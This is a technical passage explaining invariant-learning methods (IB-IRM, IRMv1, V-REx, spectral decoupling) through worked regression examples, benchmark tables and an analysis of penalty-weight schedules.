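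In the cow and camel example, if the background agrees with the animal 90% of the time, a representation with both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Either feature alone has an entropy of one bit, but predicting from the background alone gives a 10% error rate. Among the representations that allow zero error, the one with the least entropy keeps only the animal.

Ahuja and colleagues extend this to many dimensions. They assume that in training the spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus independent, bounded noise W with mean zero. The argument has three steps:

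1. Any linear score can be written as a(z) + b·W, where a(z) collects everything that depends on the stable features z, and b holds the weights on the spurious features.
2. If the score has the right sign for every value of the noise, a(z) must have the right sign by itself, because the noise can push the score in either direction. Dropping b·W therefore changes no decision.
3. Adding independent noise to a quantity raises its entropy. Dropping b·W lowers it, so the least-entropy solution has b = 0 and ignores the spurious features.

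The bottleneck can't replace the IRM constraint when the stable features are only partially informative. Suppose the label is 1 when two stable bits differ, with some noise, and a spurious bit copies the label with fewer errors. The stable pair has two bits of entropy and the spurious bit has one, so low error and low entropy both favour the spurious bit. Only the change in its error rate between domains shows that it is spurious. Some problems need both terms. Suppose one spurious feature copies the label with an error rate that changes between domains, and another copies the stable feature with a constant error rate. IRM can exclude only the first, and the bottleneck then removes the second.

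In its exact form, IB-IRM minimises the entropy of the output subject to IRM's constraint and a limit on the average risk. To make this trainable, Ahuja and colleagues turn the constraints into weighted terms, use the IRMv1 penalty for invariance, and replace entropy with variance. The last step relies on a standard fact about continuous quantities. Among all those with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so

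h(Z) ≤ ½·log(2πe·Var(Z))

where h is the continuous version of entropy. Lowering the variance lowers this upper limit. The resulting objective, with a constant absorbed into ν, is

Σ_e R_e(Φ) + λ·Σ_e ‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² + ν·Var(Φ)

Setting λ = 0 gives IB-ERM.

The limit can be very loose. If Z lies within 0.005 of either +10 or −10, with one cluster for each class, its entropy h(Z) is about −3.9 nats, but its variance is 100, which only limits the entropy to 3.7 nats. These two tight clusters are highly compressed and separate the classes, yet the variance penalty on them is large. Researchers debate how closely clustering and compression are related, and *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) examines the question using networks that add noise to their representations.

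### Which variance

The penalty can use the variance of the output or of an earlier layer, computed within each domain or over the pooled data. The theorem concerns the entropy of the output within each domain, but the final objective uses the pooled variance because pooled entropy is an upper bound on the average entropy within domains. Ahuja and colleagues found that the two versions worked equally well.

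The choice of layer made more difference. On coloured digits, the penalty was much more effective on the layer just before the logits than on the logits. On wildlife photographs, it was applied within each domain to the 2,048 features that a pretrained network computes. Variance at an earlier layer is a different quantity from variance at the output, which is closely related to the squared logits that spectral decoupling penalises.

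Pooling also adds a comparison between domains, because

pooled variance = average variance within domains + variance of the domain means

If a feature has variance 1 in each of two equally large domains and means of 0 and 2, its pooled variance is 2, because the difference between the means adds 1. Penalising the pooled variance therefore penalises features whose average shifts between domains, including features the model should use. For example, a cow detector has a higher average output in a country with more cows.

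### Faster learning of the right feature

In the two-feature example, gradient descent on the plain loss does move towards the right classifier, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the variance penalty speeds this up. They use the exponential loss, e^(−m) for an example with margin m. Let p be the average rate at which background and animal agree, and write x = w₁ + w₂ and y = w₁ − w₂ for the margins when the two agree and disagree. The IB-ERM objective then splits into two parts:

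p·(e^(−x) + ν·x²) + (1 − p)·(e^(−y) + ν·y²)

Both brackets contain the same function, so x and y have the same best value, and equal x and y mean w₂ = 0. Without the penalty, x and y grow forever. Starting from zero, they follow

x = log(1 + 2pt) and y = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

at training time t. With p = 0.9, the difference x − y approaches log 9, so the background weight w₂ approaches 1.1 and never returns to zero. The ratio w₂/w₁ shrinks only because w₁ keeps growing, at a logarithmic rate.

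For p = 0.9 and ν = 0.58, the theorem guarantees that IB-ERM's ratio falls to 0.001 while ERM's is still at least 0.09. This guarantee is conservative, since solving the equations shows that IB-ERM's ratio reaches 0.001 within 20 units of time, when ERM's is about 0.38.

ERM would also eventually solve the problem this theorem describes. Ahuja and colleagues note that with noisy labels and scrambled inputs, plain gradient descent may approach a solution that still uses the spurious features.

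### Linear tests and images

The first experiments used a set of small linear problems that other researchers had designed to expose failures of invariance methods. Ahuja and colleagues averaged over 50 random datasets and chose the penalty weights with held-out data from the training domains. The errors were these:

| Problem | Stable features informative | Domains | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
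|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | Partially | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 |
| Cows and camels (error rate) | Fully | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels (error rate) | Fully | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Second classification problem (error rate) | Partially | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Second classification problem (error rate) | Partially | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

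IB-ERM almost solves the cow and camel problem, as the theory predicts, and IRM does best where the stable features are partially informative. But IB-IRM, the method with the widest guarantee, fails on cows and camels with six domains. The cause must be the approximations, the optimisation or the choice of two penalty weights from only 20 random settings. IB-IRM also inherits the known failures of the IRMv1 penalty, which *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) confirms.

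On images, the test accuracies were these:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in ten colours | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita, one test location | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

The task in the ten-colour data is to name the digit. Each digit has its own colour in all images of one training domain and about 90% of the other, while test colours are random. The bottleneck adds more than 11 points, but a network trained without the misleading colours reaches 99%, so more than two thirds of the gap remains. Support overlap also can't explain ERM's failure here, since the second training domain contains digits in the wrong colours and the test set has no new ones. Slow learning, as in the speed theorem, is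 a more plausible cause.

The COCO experiment is a better match for the main theorem, because its test images have background colours that never occur in training. IB-ERM gains nine points there with an untuned penalty weight of 1. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the gain of 6.6 points comes from three runs, and ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

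On the original Colored MNIST, IB-ERM's 50.2% beats ERM but is no better than guessing. All four methods in that row relied on test-domain data for tuning. When tuned on training domains instead, they all scored below 20%.

### When the wrong feature has the least entropy

Animal shapes vary much more than the colour of grass, so penalising entropy can favour the background. Deng and Jia construct two cases where this happens. In one, the stable feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign gives the label. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 according to the label in the first training domain, and +0.5 or −0.5 in the second. Both features allow perfect prediction, but the stable one has 2.58 bits of entropy and the spurious one has one bit. IB-IRM selects the spurious feature, and in a test domain where its sign is reversed, every prediction is wrong.

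Deng and Jia prove that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail when the spurious features separate the classes perfectly across the pooled training domains and have less entropy than the stable features in each domain. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes that the spurious features are a noisy function of the stable ones and therefore contain extra randomness. Perfect separation becomes likely when there are many spurious features and few domains. No method can distinguish the two kinds of feature using such data alone.

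Their remedy, counterfactual supervision, obtains extra information from a person:

1. Train with IB-ERM, and separate the part of the input that the representation uses from the part it ignores.
2. Take one example and make two altered copies, setting the used part to extreme values in opposite directions and leaving the rest alone.
3. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels are the same, the used part does not affect the label, so it is spurious.
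4. Remove the spurious part from all inputs and start again. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

For linear data, Deng and Jia prove that this procedure finds the stable features even with a single training domain. They also tested it on a synthetic problem where the stable features had more entropy but separated the classes by a wider margin. With one domain, ERM had an average error of 0.16, adding the bottleneck alone (IB-ERM) raised this to a useless 0.50, and their method lowered it to 0.11. On coloured digits, their method reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM and 9.9% for both ERM and IB-ERM. It still failed in some runs, which they attribute to using variance in place of entropy. The procedure also requires a person to label the altered inputs, and an image pushed far along an arbitrary direction may be unrecognisable.

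A larger penalty weight does not necessarily correct the choice of feature. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, show that for jointly Gaussian data the best representation consists of fixed directions multiplied by gains. The weight changes only the gains, so more compression can remove a direction but not introduce a new one. For pooled data from several domains, their analysis needs an extra term for how well the domains' conditional distributions align.

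### Shrinking the features

Because variance depends on scale, rescaling can shrink a penalty on the variance of the features without changing any prediction, provided the classifier is free to adapt. Multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100, for example, divides the penalty by 10,000. In the limit the penalty vanishes, leaving the ERM objective. Shannon entropy, the H defined above, avoids this problem because relabelling values as smaller numbers does not make them more predictable.

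Ahuja and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by keeping the norms of Φ and w between fixed positive limits. The problem also does not arise when the penalty is on the output and the loss is cross-entropy, because shrinking the output raises the loss. But their ten-colour experiment penalised the layer before the logits and used no weight decay, so nothing in the objective stopped the last layer from growing. Any benefit in that experiment must come from the course of training rather than from the exact minimum.

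Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, limit the mutual information without using variance. Their network turns each input into a normal distribution, from which it draws the representation Z. The penalty is the average divergence between that distribution q(z|x) and a reference distribution r(z), which is never smaller than I(X; Z). For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a standard normal reference, it is

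½·(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

Shrinking the mean and the noise together no longer makes the penalty vanish, since −log s² grows as s approaches zero.

They also replace the IRMv1 term with the difference between the losses of two classifiers, one that predicts the label from Z and one that predicts it from Z and the identity of the domain. If the second has a lower loss, the relation between Z and the label differs between domains. This invariance penalty allows nonlinear classifiers, but training has to fit both classifiers along with the representation.

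In Li and colleagues' tests on the ten-colour digits, this method reached 74.2%, against 71.8% for IB-IRM, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The comparison is hard to interpret because they report 11.2% for ERM and 58.5% for IB-ERM, whereas Ahuja and colleagues found 60.3% and 71.8% on data described in the same way. Li and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn to measure its contribution, but those results are identical to two decimals in two different experiments, which suggests a copying error.

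Across seven image collections, their method averaged 64.9% accuracy and ERM averaged 63.2%, but the method is sensitive to the bottleneck weight. Raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced accuracy on rotated digits from 97.3% to 63.2%.

### Confidence in new domains

A bottleneck may also affect a model's *calibration*, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For two classes, a model that is perfectly calibrated in every domain meets a version of IRM's condition, because a given output then corresponds to the same average label in every domain.

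Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, used this measure to compare ERM with five approximations of IRM. On rotated digits and the PACS and VLCS image collections, they stopped training at a set validation accuracy so that the methods would be comparable. The results in the test domains, over three runs, were these:

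| Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 78.3% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| Average calibration error | 9.93% | 9.74% | 7.42% |
| Calibration error, rotated digits | 5.27% | 3.98% | 1.58% |
| Calibration error, PACS | 11.99% | 13.35% | 12.85% |
| Calibration error, VLCS | 12.53% | 11.90% | 7.84% |

IB-IRM had the lowest average calibration error of all six methods with nearly the same accuracy, although it was slightly worse than ERM on PACS. On Colored MNIST, with the IRM weight fixed at 10,000, a larger bottleneck weight improved both accuracy and calibration in the test domain. Yoshida and Naganuma take this as evidence that the bottleneck helps the network learn invariant features.

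Calibration alone is weak evidence for that, because a model that always gives both classes a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on balanced data. On Colored MNIST, the methods with the best test accuracy made predictions close to 50%. Yoshida and Naganuma also warn against regularising too strongly. On rotated digits, raising the IRMv1 weight reduced the calibration error but sharply lowered accuracy.

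### What compression can throw away

The least-entropy argument relies on the assumption that losing unused information is harmless. Suppose a cow's head and its body are each enough to identify it perfectly in the training photographs. The smallest sufficient representation keeps only one of them. It might keep only the head, and then it fails on a new picture where a fence hides the head. ERM has no penalty that favours discarding the body, and spectral decoupling encourages the network to use both.

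Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, make this concern part of a general theory. They show that success in new domains is possible only if the representation preserves all the information in the input about the stable features. Methods that restrict the representation to remove spurious features can violate this condition. Training data from enough varied domains make it possible to tell which features are safe to drop, but when there are only a few domains, a bottleneck may discard stable information, and this will not show in the training error.

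Compression also hinders the related task of recognising inputs from outside the training domains. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) starts from the idealised case in which supervised training keeps only the information relevant to the label. A network trained on one kind of medical scan could then lose the features that all such scans share, since they don't help to distinguish one diagnosis from another, and so be unable to tell that a holiday photograph is not a scan.

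## The four penalties on one small regression problem

With two inputs and squared error, all four penalties can be compared exactly on the same data. In Problem A, every domain follows these equations:

- X₁ = N₁, with variance 1
- Y = X₁ + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 1
- X₂ = Y + N₂, where N₂ has variance τ²

The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean zero. The variance τ² is 0.2 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other. Y might be a patient's temperature, X₁ the severity of an infection, and X₂ the reading of a thermometer that is more precise in one hospital than in the other. X₁ is stable, because the average label at X₁ = x is x in every domain. X₂ is spurious, because its relation to the label depends on τ².

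Take a predictor f = aX₁ + bX₂ and write s = a + b. Substituting the equations gives its error:

Y − f = (1 − s)·X₁ + (1 − b)·N_Y − b·N₂

The three parts are independent, so their variances add up to the risk:

R_e = (1 − s)² + (1 − b)² + τ²b²

X₂ is useful for prediction because it contains N_Y, the part of the label that X₁ cannot predict. But using X₂ also adds the measurement noise N₂ to the prediction, and N₂ is the only term that depends on the domain.

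ERM sets s = 1 and minimises the sum of the other two terms at the average τ² of 0.5. This gives b = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 and a = 1/3, with training risks of 0.20 and 0.47. The stable predictor, a = 1 and b = 0, has a risk of 1 in every domain, so it does much worse in training. But in a new domain with τ² = 10, ERM's risk is 4.56. When s = 1, a positive weight b on X₂ gives a lower risk than the stable predictor only if τ² is below 2/b − 1, which is 2 for ERM.

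Group DRO, which minimises the highest risk among the training domains, barely changes this. The domain with τ² = 0.8 always has the higher risk, so group DRO fits that domain alone and gets b = 0.56.

### V-REx and IRMv1 remove the spurious input slowly

The two training risks differ by 0.6b², so their variance is 0.09b⁴. V-REx keeps s = 1, and setting the derivative of its objective to zero leaves

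6b + 0.36·β·b³ = 4

For IRMv1, the derivative of a domain's risk with respect to the fixed classifier is 2(E[f²] − E[fY]), or

2·[ s² + (1 + τ²)b² − s − b ]

If this is zero in both domains, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.6b² = 0. So b is zero, and s is then either 0 or 1. The IRMv1 penalty therefore vanishes only at the zero predictor and the stable predictor, and the risk term favours the stable one. The exact solutions at finite weights are these, with squared error taken without the factor of ½ and both objectives summed over domains:

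| Penalty weight | V-REx: a, b | V-REx: risk at τ² = 10 | IRMv1: a, b | IRMv1: risk at τ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.33, 0.67 | 4.56 | 0.33, 0.67 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 0.44, 0.56 | 3.34 | 0.75, 0.39 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.63, 0.37 | 1.75 | 0.92, 0.21 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.98, 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99, 0.05 | 0.93 |

Neither method reaches b = 0. Increasing b slightly from 0 lowers the summed risk at a rate of 4, while the slope of b⁴ there is zero, so the penalised objective also falls. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* finds the same gradual decline for V-REx in a different model, with some weight left on the spurious feature at any finite penalty.

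The V-REx solutions also show what extrapolation means here. Each is the predictor that ERM would find in a single domain with

τ² = 0.5 + 0.09·β·b²

For the four weights in the table, this is 0.78, 1.7, 4.0 and 9.2. At β = 10, V-REx still fits b for a noise level inside the training range, and its b is almost the same as group DRO's. At β = 100, it fits b for a noise level twice as high as any in the data, because it gives the easier domain a weight of −3.1 and the harder one 5.1.

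This also explains why some risks in the table are below the stable predictor's risk of 1. At τ² = 10 the thermometer is noisy but still useful, and the best weight on it is 1/11. Ignoring it is the right choice only if the noise in new domains could be arbitrarily large. With β = 10,000, V-REx has a lower risk than the stable predictor until τ² reaches about 19.

IRMv1 and V-REx approach the same solution along different paths. V-REx lowers b and raises a by the same amount, while under IRMv1 a gets close to 1 early on and s rises above 1. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the solutions of the gradient conditions as the points where several ellipsoids meet. With two inputs these are ellipses, one for each domain, and in Problem A they touch at the stable predictor and at the zero predictor without crossing. Near the stable predictor, the gap between the ellipses grows only as b², so the smallest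 IRMv1 penalty for a given b is proportional to b⁴, as it is for V-REx.

The smallest IRMv1 penalty, however, is 0.72b⁴, eight times the V-REx penalty. When the weights are large, b is about 2.2/β^(1/3) for V-REx and 1.1/λ^(1/3) for IRMv1, so V-REx needs eight times the weight to suppress X₂ equally. If IRMv1 averages its penalty over the domains instead of summing it, the factor is four. The effect of a given weight also depends on the units. Multiplying the label and both inputs by 10 multiplies the risks by 100 and both penalties by 10,000, so the same weight becomes 100 times as strong relative to the risks. Comparing V-REx and IRMv1 at the same numerical weight is therefore not a fair test of either.

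### A second change can hide the spurious input

Problem A is easy for both methods because only τ² changes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) uses the same equations but also lets the distribution of X₁ differ between its two training domains. Citing Arjovsky and colleagues, it states that IRM with an unlimited penalty weight reaches the stable predictor. This is not guaranteed with only two domains.

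Suppose that X₁ has variance 4 in the domain with τ² = 0.2 and variance 1 in the domain with τ² = 0.8. The two ellipses now cross, and one of the new crossing points is a = 0.55, b = 0.5. The training risks there are 0.31 and 0.45, so this predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the stable one. It also satisfies the original IRM constraint because the variables are normal and the average label at any output value equals that value in both domains. The fault is therefore not in the approximation.

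V-REx fails in a similar way. If b is 0.5 and s is either 0.78 or 1.22, the risk is exactly 0.5 in both domains. The extra error from misjudging X₁ is larger in the domain where X₁ varies more, which offsets the lower measurement noise there. With τ² = 10 and the variance of X₁ back at 1, the IRM solution has a risk of 2.75 and the V-REx solution has a risk of 2.80.

A third training domain where X₁ has variance 1 and τ² is 0.5 removes both false solutions, because it differs from one of the other domains only in τ². The linear theorem for IRM also suggests that two domains may be too few, since it requires more than three when a representation reduces two inputs to one number.

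At the other extreme, *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) considers a second input that is unrelated to the label and whose distribution shifts between domains. It proves that V-REx and IRMv1 both learn the stable predictor. The V-REx penalty by itself only makes b zero, and the risk term then sets a to 1. ERM would also learn this predictor if the noises are independent, since the second input then doesn't help predict the label.

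### Output size and variance shrink everything

Spectral decoupling penalises squared logits. The equivalent for a numerical label is to add ν·E_e[f²] to each domain's risk. For a linear model with squared error, the solution is the ERM predictor divided by 1 + ν:

a = 1/(3(1 + ν)) and b = 2/(3(1 + ν))

Both weights shrink together, so b/s stays at 2/3 for every ν.

A bottleneck penalty on the output gives the same result. For any predictor,

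E[f²] = Var(f) + (E[f])²

In Problem A every input has mean zero, so the last term vanishes, and penalising the variance of the output is the same as penalising its size. Computing the variance within domains or over the pooled data gives the same penalty. The variance and size penalties would differ if the model had an intercept and the label had a nonzero mean, such as 5. With centred inputs, the size penalty would pull the average prediction down to 5/(1 + ν), while the variance penalty would leave it at 5.

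When they solve their two-bit problem for IB-ERM, Jin and colleagues instead define the bottleneck as the spread of the output among examples with the same label. In Problem A this spread is a²/2 + τ²b². Adding it with ν = 1 gives a = 2/7 and b = 4/7, so X₂ still gets twice the weight of X₁, as it does at any other ν. With an unlimited penalty weight and noisy inputs, Jin and colleagues find that IB-ERM collapses to the zero predictor.

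At ν = 2, the ERM predictor shrunk to a third of its size minimises the average objective, with a value of 1.44. The objective is 3.00 for the stable predictor and 3.67 for the unshrunk ERM predictor. The stable predictor also has the smaller average squared output of these two (1 against 1.67), so comparing only them would wrongly suggest that a large enough ν favours the stable predictor.

Shrinking lowers the risk in a new domain because it weakens the spurious part along with the rest. At τ² = 10, the best choice is ν ≈ 2.5, which lowers the risk from 4.56 to 1.53. That is still higher than the stable predictor's risk of 1. Larger values of ν move the risk towards 2, the risk of always predicting zero.

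So neither penalty separates the stable input from the spurious one in Problem A. Each was designed for a situation that doesn't arise here. Spectral decoupling needs the training dynamics of cross-entropy, where a strong feature can leave the others unlearned. *Gradient Starvation* contrasts this with squared error, under which a linearised network has linear dynamics and learns the principal directions independently. In Problem A, ERM already learns to use both inputs, but it gives too much weight to X₂.

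The bottleneck penalty is useful only when several predictors have equally low error but differ in how compressed they are. In classification, zero error fixes only the sign of the output, so predictors with zero error can still differ in output variance. In regression, zero error means that f equals Y on all the training data, so all predictors with zero error have the same output variance there and incur the same penalty. Removing the label noise from Problem A doesn't make the penalty useful either, because the risk becomes (1 − s)² + τ²b² and ERM alone finds the stable predictor.

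Ahuja and colleagues saw this pattern in their regression test with six training domains. The mean squared error was 33.7 for ERM, 32.0 for IB-ERM and 23.0 for IRM, compared with 22.2 for a model trained on data without the misleading correlation. These averages are rough because the errors varied enormously from one random dataset to the next.

Combining the IRM and bottleneck penalties works in Problem A if the bottleneck is weak. An unlimited IRM weight leaves only the stable and zero predictors, so partial shrinkage is impossible. The average objective is 1 + ν for the stable predictor and 2 for the zero predictor. The combination therefore picks the stable predictor when ν is below 1 and collapses to zero when ν is above 1. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem rules out this collapse by capping the average risk at a level between the variance of the label noise and the variance of the label,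 here between 1 and 2.

### When the label noise changes instead

Problem B is the example that opens Arjovsky and colleagues' paper on IRM. The equations have the same form, but now the precision of X₂ is constant, with Var(N₂) = 1. The variances of X₁ and of the label noise N_Y are both σ², which is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The risk is

R_e = σ²·[ (1 − s)² + (1 − b)² ] + b²

Fitting each domain separately shows which relation is stable:

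| Inputs used | Best weights at σ² = 10 | Best weights at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | a = 1 | a = 1 |
| X₂ only | b = 0.952 | b = 0.976 |
| Both | a = 0.091, b = 0.909 | a = 0.048, b = 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both domains. But this stable predictor has risks of 10 and 20, because it cannot predict the label noise. The predictor that copies X₂ (a = 0, b = 1) has an error of −N₂, so its risk is 1 in both domains.

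The V-REx penalty is 25·[(1 − s)² + (1 − b)²]², which is zero only for the predictor that copies X₂. The IRMv1 condition in each domain is

σ²·(s² − s + b² − b) + b² = 0

This can hold for both values of σ² only if b is zero, so the solutions are again the stable predictor and the zero predictor. As their weights increase, the two methods therefore move in opposite directions from the same ERM solution. The weight b on the spurious input changes as follows:

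| Penalty weight | b under V-REx | b under IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The penalties on output size and output variance again divide the ERM predictor by 1 + ν, so almost all of its weight stays on X₂.

Rosenfeld and colleagues explain the split between IRM and V-REx by their different requirements. IRM requires the average label given the representation to be the same in every domain, while V-REx also requires the variance of the label around that average to be the same. In Problem B, X₁ meets the IRM requirement, but the variance around its prediction is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that for linear models V-REx is just as prone to bad solutions as IRM, so its stricter requirement doesn't make it safer in general.

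*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives the same contrast for equations with arbitrary coefficients. Equal risks lead to the causal predictor if only the noise in the effect changes between domains, and to the predictor that uses the effect alone if only the noise in the label changes.

If the thermometer's noise variance rises from 1 to 100 in a new hospital, copying its reading has a risk of 100, while the stable predictor's risk stays between 10 and 20 as long as σ² remains in its training range. If σ² rises to 100 instead and the thermometer's noise variance stays at 1, the stable predictor has a risk of 100 and copying the reading has a risk of 1.

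## How the penalty weight changes what is learned

A penalty weight of 0 gives ERM, but even a tiny positive weight can matter, because many settings of a large network fit the training data equally well. As the weight approaches zero, exact minimisation selects the predictor with the lowest penalty among those with the lowest risk. As the weight grows without limit, it minimises the penalty first and uses risk only to break ties. A vanishingly small weight is enough for the cow and camel problem, because several classifiers make no training errors and the penalty only has to choose among them. Colored MNIST needs a large weight, because the colour rule has a lower training error than the shape rule.

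Without the risk term, nothing excludes a constant predictor. On data with balanced classes, a network whose representation and logits are zero for every image has an IRMv1 gradient of zero, a cross-entropy risk of log 2 in every domain, logits of size zero and a representation with no variance, so all four penalties are zero. Spectral decoupling with a very large weight always produces this constant predictor, because no other predictor has logits of size zero. IRMv1 and V-REx also give zero penalty to some useful predictors, but the risk term has to guide training towards them, and its influence is weak at a penalty weight of 100,000.

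### Starting with plain training

In Arjovsky and colleagues' code for Colored MNIST, the penalty weight starts at 1 and later jumps to its full value in a single step. One published script built on that code makes the jump after 190 of 501 training steps, to a weight of about 191,000. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version on GitHub, had raised the penalty gradually, but its developer could not find settings that made training stable. After looking at the original code, the developer concluded that training should effectively start as ERM.

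After the penalty weight jumps, the original code divides the whole loss by it. R + λP and R/λ + P have the same minimiser, but the division stops the penalty's gradient from becoming 191,000 times larger. Krueger and colleagues achieved much the same effect by lowering the learning rate in proportion when they raised the weight.

DomainBed, the benchmark code by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, restarts the optimiser when the penalty weight jumps instead of dividing the loss by that weight. The optimiser, Adam, scales each step using a running average of squared gradients over about the last thousand steps. Restarting it discards the old average, which would otherwise lag behind when gradients become much larger late in training. With the usual settings, this lag can make steps more than six times their normal length.

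The timing of the jump matters a great deal. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results when they raised the weight after about 100 epochs (full passes through the data). Raising it too early pushed the network towards a constant predictor before it had learned any useful features. When they raised it too late, the network had begun to memorise individual images, so its risks were close to zero in both domains. Both penalties were then close to zero too, even though the network still used colour. An exponential schedule did clearly worse than the sudden jump but still beat 50% accuracy.

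Krueger and colleagues suggest sharply raising the penalty weight when the gap between accuracy on the training images and on held-out images from the same domains starts to grow, which requires no test data. Their networks learned the colour rule within a few epochs, but accuracy on grey versions of the images kept rising after that, so the extra epochs of plain training were useful. They based this hypothesis on Colored MNIST runs and say it needs testing on another task. Pezeshki and colleagues switched on the spectral decoupling penalty at a similar point, when overfitting began.

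A good penalty weight for one task is a poor guide to a good weight for another. Krueger and colleagues searched weights between 100 and 1,000,000 for Colored MNIST with covariate shift. They chose 0.1 for both IRM and V-REx on photographs, and used a weight of 1 after 10,000 iterations on the simulated robot tasks.

### A trap near zero

A single feature shows why an early IRMv1 penalty is harmful. Suppose X has variance 1 and E[XY] = 0.5 in every domain, so that it is perfectly stable, and the predictor is βX. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk is a constant plus β²/2 − 0.5β, and the IRMv1 penalty is β²(β − 0.5)². The slope of the average risk plus λ times the average penalty is

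(0.5 − β)·[ 2λβ(0.5 − 2β) − 1 ]

The correct value is β = 0.5, where the penalty is zero. But β(0.5 − 2β) has a maximum of 1/32, so at any λ above 16 the bracket is positive for some β below 0.25, and the objective has a second minimum near zero. At λ = 100, a model that starts from β = 0 stops at β = 0.010. If the model is first trained without the penalty until it reaches β = 0.5, it stays there when λ is raised.

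The same start can protect a spurious feature. Let E[XY] be 0.5 in one domain and 0.7 in the other, so that plain training gives β = 0.6. The average penalty is now

β²·[ (β − 0.6)² + 0.01 ]

which has one minimum at zero and another at about 0.58. Once λ exceeds about 50, the objective is lower near zero, but gradient descent from 0.6 stays close to 0.58 at any weight. A network that has also learned a stable feature may be able to escape by relying on that feature more.

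V-REx does not trap the stable feature this way, because the two risks are equal at every β. On Colored MNIST, an early V-REx penalty probably does harm because the network learns colour first, which makes the risks unequal, and the penalty then pushes the outputs back towards zero before the network has learned shape.

### Batch size

The original Colored MNIST code uses all the training images in every step. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that such large batches make IRM training unstable and can give a false impression of which IRM variant is best. Small batches gave higher accuracy on Colored MNIST for every variant. Plain small-batch training also beat three existing techniques for training with large batches, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions whose loss stays low when the parameters change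 slightly.

Batch size also changes the penalty itself. Sampling noise inflates the IRMv1 penalty more when batches are small, unless training uses two independent batches. V-REx has a similar bias because the risks of two small batches differ by chance. With error rates as risks and n images per domain, the expected V-REx penalty on Colored MNIST is

- 0.0025 + 0.0625/n for the colour rule
- 0.09375/n for the shape rule

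The shape rule makes more errors, so its measured error rate varies more. With 12 images or fewer from each domain, its expected penalty is higher than the colour rule's, so a larger penalty weight favours the colour rule. Small batches may help IRM on Colored MNIST, but they can't be arbitrarily small.

### Removing a feature or only shrinking it

In Problem A, no finite weight on V-REx or IRMv1 brought the coefficient on the spurious input to zero. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui explain when a penalty can remove a feature and when it can only shrink it. They borrow their method from Landau's theory of phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation as the temperature rises. When the network barely uses a feature, the first few terms of the objective's expansion determine what happens to that feature.

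Their basic model has one feature X and a predictor βX, where β = wθ is the product of two weights, as in a very small two-layer network. The objective is, up to a constant,

−a·wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ)·w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, E[XY]
- m is the curvature of the loss, here E[X²]
- μ is the amount of weight decay
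- γ is how much the feature varies between domains
- λ₂ and λ₄ are the weights of two kinds of penalty

The λ₂ penalty is quadratic in the network's weights, and the λ₄ penalty is quartic, because it depends on β², which is w²θ².

At a minimum, the derivatives with respect to w and θ are both zero:

(μ + λ₂γ)·w = θ·[a − (m + λ₄γ)β]

μ·θ = w·[a − (m + λ₄γ)β]

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling wθ gives the square of the bracket, and solving for β gives

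|β*| = [ |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)) ]₊ / (m + λ₄γ)

The subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. Increasing λ₂ lowers the numerator, which reaches zero at the finite weight

λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

Increasing λ₄ only enlarges the denominator, so β* shrinks but never reaches zero.

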